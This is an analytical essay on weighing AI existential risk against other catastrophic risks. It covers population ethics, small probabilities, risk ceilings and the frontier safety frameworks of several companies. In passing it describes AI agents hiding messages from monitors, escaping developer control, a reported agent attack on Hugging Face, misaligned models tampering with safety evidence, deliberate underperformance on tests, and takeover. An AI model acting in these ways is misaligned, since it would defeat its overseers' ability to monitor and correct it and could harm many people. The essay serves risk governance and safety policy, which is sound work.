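The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for putting existential risk first in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He starts from the fact that people can recover from a pandemic that kills millions but not from extinction. He cites a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the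 two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing.

If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be 10 million billion (10<sup>16</sup>) future lives. On that estimate, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives on average.

People disagree about whether those lives belong in the calculation. On a total view of population ethics, a good life that never begins is a loss, while on a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and never existing isn't bad for anyone. On the second view, extinction would be bad mainly for the 8 billion people alive today. Takeover would still have the most expected deaths in the sample register, but there would be much less reason to give it a separate tier. An assessor could also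 discount future welfare. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future with today's population counts for about as much as 100 undiscounted years.

Bostrom concluded that people who want to do the most good overall should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered this principle, known as maxipok, as a rule of thumb and acknowledged that people have other moral aims, so it is weaker than strict lexical priority.

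### A one-in-a-trillion reduction

Suppose an organisation can fund only one of two projects. The first would prevent the pandemic in entry A, and the second would lower the chance of takeover by one in a trillion. Among people alive today, the first would prevent 40,000 expected deaths and the second 0.008. Strict lexical priority would still require the organisation to choose the second, provided the pandemic couldn't end humanity.

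Even Bostrom's argument about future people doesn't always support that choice. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, the second project saves 10,000 on average, fewer than the 40,000 deaths the first would prevent. A larger estimate, such as one that assumes people will settle other planets, could reverse the result. This reasoning uses expected value rather than strict lexical priority, which gives the same answer however many lives are at stake.

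The rule would also make the second tier almost irrelevant, because nearly every choice affects existential risk a little. Moving two engineers to hospital security leaves fewer to watch for escaped agents, and even a new software supplier may make a powerful model slightly easier to steal. These effects may be tiny, but they are hardly ever exactly equal across options, so the organisation would make almost every decision on the first tier alone. It would choose its software supplier by guessing at the effect on takeover, and entries B and C would rarely influence a decision.

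An obvious remedy is to treat small differences in existential risk as ties. Say that a difference of less than 1 in a million counts as a tie, and that the organisation has three plans with these invented figures:

| Plan | Existential risk | Other expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10.0 in a million | 300 |
| Y | 10.6 in a million | 200 |
| Z | 11.2 in a million | 100 |

Plans X and Y tie on existential risk, so Y ranks above X because it has fewer other deaths. Z ranks above Y for the same reason. But X ranks above Z, because Z's existential risk is higher by 1.2 in a million, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. Each plan ranks below one of the others, so the organisation has no best plan.

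Fixed bands avoid the circle. If the organisation rounds each risk down to a whole number per million, X and Y share a band and Z falls in a worse one. But then the edges of the bands matter far too much. The organisation would ignore a rise from 10.0 to 10.9 in a million, but treat the smaller rise from 10.9 to 11.1 as outweighing any number of ordinary deaths.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

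Another remedy is to ignore any existential risk whose probability is below a cut-off. This would keep far-fetched scenarios out of the first tier, but the result would depend on how finely the analyst divides the risks. With a cut-off of 0.01% over five years, takeover (entry D) stays in the register as a single entry because its chance is 0.1%. But if an analyst divides it into 100 pathways, according to which company built the system and how it gained power, and each has a 0.001% chance, they all fall below the cut-off. Takeover then disappears from the register, although its total probability hasn't changed. A company could do this on purpose, but it could also happen by accident when a conscientious analyst writes detailed scenarios.

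Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the same flaw in the general theory. A 50% chance of ten more years of happy life can count as one likely outcome, or as a huge number of slightly different outcomes, one for each way those years might go, each improbable enough to ignore. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise argues that if we ignore improbable possibilities, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

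Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, called tail discounting. The assessor lines up all outcomes from worst to best and uses the most extreme slice at each end only to break ties. Splitting takeover into 100 pathways no longer matters, because pathways to the same outcome still occupy 0.1% of the line in total. If the slice is 0.01%, about nine-tenths of the takeover risk still counts.

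This version has a serious fault too. If the chance of takeover were 0.009%, all of it would lie within the slice. The organisation would then rather save one person for certain than remove a 0.009% chance that everyone dies (720,000 expected deaths). Beckstead and Thomas also find the results of tail discounting implausible.

Small risks can add up across organisations too. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) imagine a risk small enough for each local community to ignore, but almost certain to kill someone in the population as a whole. If every community ignores it, nobody takes account of a nearly certain death. Similarly, 1,000 AI companies might each release a system with an independent 0.001% chance of causing a takeover. Each company's risk is below the cut-off, but together they create a risk of about 1%, ten times the figure in entry D. Lundgren and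 Stefánsson point out that applying the cut-off to everyone's risks over all time would solve this, but nobody has enough information to do it.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

People accept these problems because the alternative can seem absurd. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on mosquito nets, which would certainly save one life, or on speculative physics research, which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Someone who maximises expected value must fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

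One of Monton's reasons is that nobody lives long enough for such unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that this matters less for moral decisions, because many people make them and the results can average out across the world. This reply works better for donations than for extinction, since humanity can't make up for extinction with later successes.

Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that small chances don't matter. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. Rejecting long shots also has odd consequences. Either the ranking of two gambles can change when all their stakes are multiplied by the same number, or minute differences in probability can matter absurdly much.

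Beckstead and Thomas show that every position in this dispute has unwelcome implications. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 0.1% lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die that night.

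A "reckless" theory accepts every swap, while a "timid" one at some point refuses to take a tiny extra risk for any reward, however large. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Plans X, Y and Z broke that principle.

Beckstead and Thomas find the costs of both recklessness and timidity troubling. A common way to justify timidity is to say that total value has an upper limit. If it does, the value of helping people here could depend on how many happy lives already exist in other galaxies, which seems irrelevant to whether we should help them.

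None of this is a good reason to drop entry D. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and the register's 0.1% is two trillion times as high. The dispute matters more for a project that has only a tiny effect on the risk of takeover. An estimate that a project lowers the risk by one in a trillion is almost certainly a guess, and the project could just as easily raise the risk by that much. An assessor can reject such a project for lack of evidence without adopting a general rule about small probabilities.

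### How much future there is to save

Bostrom's argument assumes that humanity will probably last a very long time if it survives the present danger. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges this assumption. People who think existential risk is high usually conclude that reducing it is astronomically valuable, but Thorstad argues that high risk makes reducing it less valuable.

A simple model shows why. Suppose humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. Anyone who survives the present century can expect a future worth v/r, counting this century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is

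*f × r × v/r = f × v*

Eliminating this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A higher risk leaves more to prevent, but it also means that the survivors are likely to die out sooner, and these two effects cancel out.

If life keeps improving, so that the second century is worth twice as much as the first and the third three times as much, the gain becomes f × v/r. Eliminating this century's risk is then worth 1,000 times the value of the first century if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only five times if it is 20%.

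Believers in astronomical value can reply that the danger is temporary, a view called the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is 20% this century but only 1 in 10,000 in each later century, eliminating this century's risk is worth 2,000 centuries in the first model. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported and concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable, "but perhaps not astronomically so".

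*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper by Thorstad, objects that this conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero. In the example above, even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true makes eliminating this century's risk worth about 21 centuries instead of one. This is a good reason to give existential risk a large weight, but the weight depends on the figures, and the calculation doesn't justify ignoring every other harm.

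### Futures that are worse but not ruined

Some people who agree that the long-term future matters most have recently criticised maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for ever. If the best available future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts.

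MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, x stands for the action and b for doing nothing useful:

*gain = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)*

The first part is the gain from lowering existential risk, and the second is the gain from improving the survivors' future. For the world government, these are +1 and −5, so the total is −4.

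Maxipok would work well if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless. Defenders might expect this because any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a permanent dictator could understand what is good and not care. Groups with different values might also divide the resources of space. The future's value could then fall anywhere between the two extremes, depending on how much each group controlled.

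A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replies that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes and maxipok would cover them. This is plausible for some dictatorships, but it makes the ranking depend on the definition's exact cutoff. A regime that destroys 91% of the future's value would be in the first tier, while one that destroys 89% would rank alongside ransomware. If a register lists the use of AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, whether anyone works on that risk could depend on which side of the cutoff it falls.

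### A pandemic in the first tier

The top tier can include misuse risks as well as loss-of-control risks, although takeover is the best-known AI risk in it. Suppose the pandemic in entry A would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity if it happened. Multiplying by its 2% likelihood gives an existential risk of 2 in 100,000, so A joins takeover in the first tier. Takeover still ranks higher, at 100 in 100,000. The escaped agents in entry C stay in the second tier, provided that entry D covers any chance that they go on to take over. Each tier then has one misuse risk and one loss-of-control risk.

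With this figure included, preventing the pandemic outright lowers existential risk by 2 in 100,000, which is 20 million times as much as the one-in-a-trillion cut in takeover risk. Under strict lexical priority, the pandemic project therefore ranks first, reversing the earlier choice between the two projects.

The pandemic's 2 million deaths don't affect that result. The pandemic's rank depends on the chance that it ends humanity. The sample register doesn't include that figure, and the evidence for it is about as thin as it is for takeover. If the chance were above 1 in 20, the pandemic would rank above takeover.

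The first tier also doesn't automatically favour work on takeover. Halving the likelihood of the pandemic would reduce existential risk by 1 in 100,000, as much as reducing the takeover risk by 1% of its current value. A biosecurity team that knows how to halve the pandemic risk could have the stronger claim to the money even under the strict rule.

### Setting a ceiling instead

A risk ceiling is the maximum probability of existential outcomes that an organisation will tolerate. The organisation must bring the probability down to the ceiling before it trades existential risk off against other risks, so existential outcomes take priority only while their probability is above the ceiling.

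Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation works in roughly this way. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* set two levels for the chance that accidents at a nuclear site kill any given member of the public. A chance above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the levels are stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

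If takeover kills everyone, entry D exposes each person to about twice the maximum tolerable risk. Its five-year probability would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.05% to meet that limit, and to 0.0005% to become broadly acceptable. Between 0.05% and 0.0005%, the organisation could weigh work on takeover against work on pandemics and cyberattacks, so a one-in-a-trillion reduction in takeover risk would no longer automatically take priority.

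The nuclear limits are probably too lenient for extinction risk. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century, and a regulator that cares about future generations might well find that too high. The limits also apply to each site separately. If ten AI companies each created a 0.05% risk of takeover, the total would be about 0.5%, so a regulator would have to divide one overall ceiling among them.

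A ceiling differs from a cut-off because it lets a company accept a risk but not ignore it, a distinction Lundgren and Stefánsson draw. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine is likely to help, but only after thinking about them. With a cut-off, the risk is dropped before anyone thinks about it. A company under a ceiling still has to estimate the risk and add up all the pathways to it, so splitting takeover into 100 parts doesn't lower the total.

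Estimating the risk is also the main difficulty. Nuclear engineers can use records of failed pumps and valves to estimate how often a serious accident will happen, but there are no such records for takeover. The rule therefore has to specify which estimate must be below the ceiling. The assessor in the earlier example put the five-year chance of takeover between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The median, 0.01%, meets a ceiling of 0.05%, but the mean, about 0.11%, doesn't. A cautious regulator might require 95% confidence that the risk is below the ceiling, and the assessor's 95th percentile is about 0.6%, more than ten times the ceiling.

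The rule must also cover cases where nobody can produce a credible estimate. In the UK, the operator of a nuclear plant has to make the case that the plant is safe. Under the same duty, an AI developer would fail to comply if it couldn't show that its risk was below the ceiling. Without that duty, a company could comply by not looking into the risk. But a strict version of the duty might halt all work on the most capable models, because nobody can yet show convincingly that the chance of takeover is below 0.05%.

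A regulator that didn't want to go that far could use the ceiling to choose requirements that inspectors can check, such as proof that a developer can shut down every copy of a model. The regulator would have to explain why meeting these requirements should keep the risk below the ceiling, and tighten them if an incident like the attack on Hugging Face showed that the explanation was wrong.

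## Keeping separate tracks, as AI developers mostly do

Developers of advanced AI manage their worst risks mainly through requirements that staff can check, rather than estimated probabilities. They put each kind of risk on its own track. For each track, specialists write a threat model, which describes who or what would cause the harm and how. They then set a capability threshold and test new models against it. A model that crosses the threshold for biological weapons gets stronger safeguards against biological misuse, regardless of its hacking ability. Developers don't rank risks across tracks, so they don't have to decide whether a pandemic matters more than an AI takeover.

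METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers. Most of them rely on capability thresholds, and eight also set conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, for example, rates three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI then matched the safeguards to each model's abilities. The ratings don't show whether OpenAI considers Sol's hacking ability or its knowledge of biology more dangerous.

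### When outcomes vary too much to measure

The main argument for treating risks differently comes from *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford University memo that drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. *Risk Tiers* recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and fixing the response to each tier in advance.

They prefer to quantify risks wherever the evidence allows. For example, a company might accept an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. Cyberattacks suit this approach because security specialists have long experience of measuring them. Small attacks should also give some warning of larger ones, since AI will help attackers break into weak systems before it helps them break into strong ones.

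The severity of loss of control is harder to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Entries C and D in the sample register are both loss of control, but D kills 160 million times as many people. When a company can't estimate severity numerically, Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. If a company can't build tiers that way either, it should base them on capabilities.

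A hypothetical set of tiers for loss of control might start with agents that hide messages from the people monitoring them. In the second tier, agents keep running for a day outside their developer's control, and in the third they are still running months later despite efforts to stop them. The top tier is takeover. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have put OpenAI in at least the first tier, without anyone needing to estimate a death toll.

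An assessor can still put a number on widely varying outcomes by taking their mean, but that mean depends mostly on the most pessimistic figures, which experts dispute. Experts can more easily agree on whether agents ran for a day outside a company's control. However, the tiers for different risks then no longer share a unit, so the third tier for loss of control might be far worse or far less bad than the third tier for cyberattacks.

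The memo therefore supports separate methods only as a stopgap. Caputo and colleagues want researchers to find ways to quantify loss of control, and governments to be able to see the total risk from all companies. Most companies have gone straight to capability tests, the memo's last resort. These tests don't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

### What the companies track

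OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on severe risks. The current versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the framework's three categories.

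| Company | Tracks mainly for misuse | Tracks that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation | Stealth and situational awareness; automated AI research |

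Anthropic has no track for cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged in its earlier policy that AI hacking could pose serious risks but put off setting a threshold. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the category without ever having set a threshold. Anthropic still tests how well its models can hack, but the policy doesn't require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

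Despite the removal, Anthropic may still consider cyberattacks harmful, because the policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most, and the company deals with other harms elsewhere, such as in its rules for users. The cyberattack in entry B, with 500 deaths, could reasonably fall outside such a policy, but an attack that shut down a continent's power grid for months would be harder to leave out. Just over six months after Anthropic dropped the category, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

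Developers also differ in how they treat persuasion. Google DeepMind has what it calls an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules on how its models behave and on their use in political campaigns.

### How bad "severe" is

OpenAI defines severe harm the same way for every category, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the sample register, the pandemic (A) and the takeover (D) meet this definition, while the cyberattack (B) and the escaped agents (C) fall well short.

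A common definition of severe harm makes it harder for a developer to require thousands of deaths before one risk counts as severe and millions before another does. But the definition sets only a minimum, so it doesn't distinguish the pandemic from extinction. It also covers only severity, so the developer could still tolerate a 1% chance of severe harm in one category and a 0.01% chance in another.

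OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Entries B and C would both qualify on their financial losses if each came from one incident. The framework also lists loss of control as a separate category. But OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so a reader has to check both documents to find out how OpenAI treats escaped agents.

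Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk", which it uses to mean the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its thresholds measure different things. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, while the threshold for misaligned AI refers to sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. If takeover kills everyone, sabotage that raised its chance by one percentage point would add 80 million expected deaths, but the policy does not specify whether one point is substantial.

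Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, but none includes a number. Its thresholds for automated research refer only to how much AI speeds up or replaces researchers' work, not to an amount of harm.

### How loss of control enters

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI systems that might act against people's wishes. Google DeepMind's applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a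 model might influence the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety.

Both companies also track automated AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, and a higher one for AI that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

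Anthropic considers its threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI systems usually grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic would not count a case where AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without the tools.

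OpenAI has no threshold for loss of control in its main framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards in "research categories". These capabilities could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, so it is still working on threat models and tests for them. Among the tracked categories, loss of control is covered mostly under self-improvement.

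That is a poor substitute for a separate threshold, because a model can escape control without being an excellent researcher. Sol was below the "High" threshold for self-improvement, yet some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on it. Its "High" rating for cybersecurity better indicated what it could do.

A track designed for misuse can also cover loss of control, since hacking takes the same skills whether a criminal or a runaway agent does it. When OpenAI released Astra, it strengthened its protections against harmful hacking "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment" (*Safety overview*). Thresholds based on ability have the advantage that nobody has to determine who would intend the harm. But two equally skilled models may differ greatly in how readily they break rules, and a company that tests only skill will miss that difference.

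Entry C, the escaped agents, fits even Anthropic's policy awkwardly. Anthropic originally had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 it changed this to a "checkpoint" that required only more testing, because it no longer thought such abilities at the original level called for stronger safeguards. None of its four current thresholds is about self-copying. Agents that escaped and caused $2 billion in damage would count only if the escape also made a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

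### What a threshold triggers

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated "High" in a category needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. The safeguards fall into three groups, for misuse, misalignment and security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, objects that the framework leaves very unclear how much assurance would be enough for misuse and misalignment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI holds both to the same standard.

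Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires them before high-risk uses inside the company. This makes sense because outsiders can't easily misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it, whereas a misaligned model can do harm as soon as employees use it. Protection against theft matters for both kinds of risk, so Google DeepMind applies it separately.

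The attack on Hugging Face happened in that gap between building a model and releasing it. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased prototype involved because it had underestimated the prototype's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as Sol. The system checks the model's internal activity for signs of trouble on every piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

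Anthropic's thresholds require more of the company for some risks than for others. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain filters, checks on trusted users, rewards for finding ways around its safeguards, and protection against theft. For misaligned AI, it promises to publish reports every three to six months describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. For automated research, it adds logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and ambitious security projects.

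GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under the current policy, crossing a threshold no longer automatically means pausing, and Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

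### Sixty-five criteria

An outside review from December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives some idea of how well these policies work as a set. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

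The median score for identifying risks, which included risk modelling (tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm), was 16%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. The reviewers wanted a maximum acceptable probability and severity of harm, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. That is a serious problem for separate tracks, because a company that doesn't state its tolerance for each risk can't show that it treats the risks consistently.

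The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, far below the 21% for measures to reduce risk in general. A company can list filters, account checks and other measures it already uses against misuse, but the reviewers mostly found descriptions of open research problems for loss of control.

The reviewers checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them, and assessed versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced. Google DeepMind's new version adds the threshold for stealth and situational awareness, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on it, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

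### Entries without a track

Some risks can fall between tracks. An organisation can check for this by taking each entry in its register and naming the threshold that would catch it. The sample register gives this result:

| Entry | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI-aided pandemic | Biological and chemical | Chemical and biological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
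| B: AI-aided cyberattack | Cybersecurity | None | Cyber |
| C: escaped AI agents | Cybersecurity, in part | Misaligned AI, but only if a later catastrophe becomes likelier | Stealth and situational awareness |
| D: AI takeover | Self-improvement, in part | Misaligned AI; automated research | Stealth and situational awareness; automated AI research |

All three companies have a clear place for the pandemic. The escaped agents have the weakest coverage, although they resemble the one large incident that has already happened. A risk that nobody has thought of yet would have no row in the table, and in the review of the twelve policies, most companies scored near zero for looking for unknown risks.

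Separate tracks can also miss combinations of risks. If a thief steals a model and starts agents that the thief can't control, the misuse team may leave the agents to the loss-of-control team, which may have planned only for agents that escape from the company's own computers. It would help to name an owner for each combination and to run an exercise in which both teams respond to the same theft.

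### Thresholds of unequal strictness

Two thresholds can look equally strict but tolerate very different amounts of harm. Suppose a company acts when a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of either the pandemic in entry A or takeover. A model just below both thresholds could then add about 2,000 expected deaths from the pandemic and 8 million from takeover without the company acting. An assessor can find such gaps by estimating the expected harm from a model just below each threshold. The common thresholds that Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 would make these estimates easier for misuse.

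A shared label can also hide differences in how strict companies are. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk and Google DeepMind's only threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add, so a model could cross the first without crossing the second. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

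Developers can have good reasons to treat risks unequally. Google DeepMind recommends tighter security for a model that can automate AI research than for one that can greatly assist cyberattacks. It reasons that defenders could also use AI and society could adapt to more cyberattacks, so the benefits of the highest security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation. For automated research, it fears that whoever obtained the model could quickly build a far more powerful one. These arguments are plausible, but without figures nobody can tell whether the difference in security is the right size.

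Google DeepMind also considers competitors when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse. If similar models with weak safeguards are already available, releasing another may add little risk. Google DeepMind rightly doesn't list this factor for misalignment, because a competitor's careless release doesn't make Google's own agents safer. As a result, the limit on misuse can loosen when another company releases a poorly safeguarded model, while the limit on misalignment doesn't change.

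### Budgets and totals

Separate tracks do not show how much to spend on each. Ziosi and colleagues point out that one purpose of risk management is to rank efforts to reduce risk, so that an organisation knows where to put its resources. Without a ranking, managers may repeat last year's budget.

Suppose a company gives its biosecurity and loss-of-control teams $10 million each. The biosecurity team's last $1 million prevents 200 expected deaths, while the loss-of-control team could prevent 800 with another $1 million. Moving $1 million from the first team to the second would prevent 600 more expected deaths, but neither team would notice because each compares only its own projects. These figures are invented, and a real estimate for work on AI takeover would be very uncertain.

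A budget that stays the same despite new evidence is easier to spot. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company should have raised its estimate of the risk from escaped agents. If it then kept the same split of funding between teams, it should be able to explain why. For example, it may have had no promising project to fund. OpenAI did change its spending by requiring the new monitoring, but only after its own agents had attacked another company.

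With separate tracks, a company can also miss its total risk. If it has five tracks and each leaves an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. Each team could truthfully report that it had met a 1% limit, and the board might never see the combined figure.

Anthropic's reports partly solve this. The company's policy requires them to cover the risk that remains in each category after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The policy doesn't specify how to combine the categories, so the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy use their own judgement to compare misuse with loss of control when they decide whether the assessment is adequate.

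Somebody at each company needs to look at the risks from all its tracks together. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. If a company divided such a team among its tracks, it could keep all the team's expertise and still have nobody looking at the risks together.

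### Decisions that need no ranking

Defenders of separate tracks can reply that most of these comparisons are unnecessary, because a ranking won't change what anyone does if money and people can't move between the tracks. A filter that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop an agent from copying itself. A virologist who tests such filters can't switch to monitoring agents next week, and an engineer who builds secure test environments can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a virus.

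Anthropic's decisions of 30 November 2026 support this reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so delaying it gives staff more time before they have to control and protect a more capable model. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

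The two decisions apply at different stages. Pausing general release keeps a model from most of the people who might misuse it, but Anthropic's staff can still use it, and it could still cause harm inside the company. Delaying pretraining postpones the risks of the next model but doesn't improve the filters on existing models. Anthropic could decide that each problem needed more time without deciding whether misuse or loss of control was worse.

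The tracks overlap somewhat, since better security protects against both thieves and runaway models. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which a single track was enough to slow a model's development. OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk. It didn't need to show that cyberattacks were worse than pandemics, or that criminals were a greater danger than the model itself.

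The reply is much weaker where tracks share resources. OpenAI could use the computing power it spends on monitoring to run other safety tests. Hacking experts can look for ways around misuse filters or for ways an agent could escape, but not both at once. If 80 of a company's 100 safety staff can each work on only one track and the other 20 can work on any, the company needs to rank risks across tracks only to assign those 20. Tracks share more resources over a longer planning period, because a company that can't retrain its virologists this month can still choose whom to hire next year.

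## How governments and regulators combine the two

Companies organise their own safety work, but governments increasingly decide which risks it must cover. Europe, California and New York each apply one set of rules to both misuse and loss of control, and leave developers to do most of the comparison. Britain and China list both kinds of risk for planning or guidance, but neither has published a ranking of the two.

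### Four risks that developers must assess in Europe

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must prove their compliance another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

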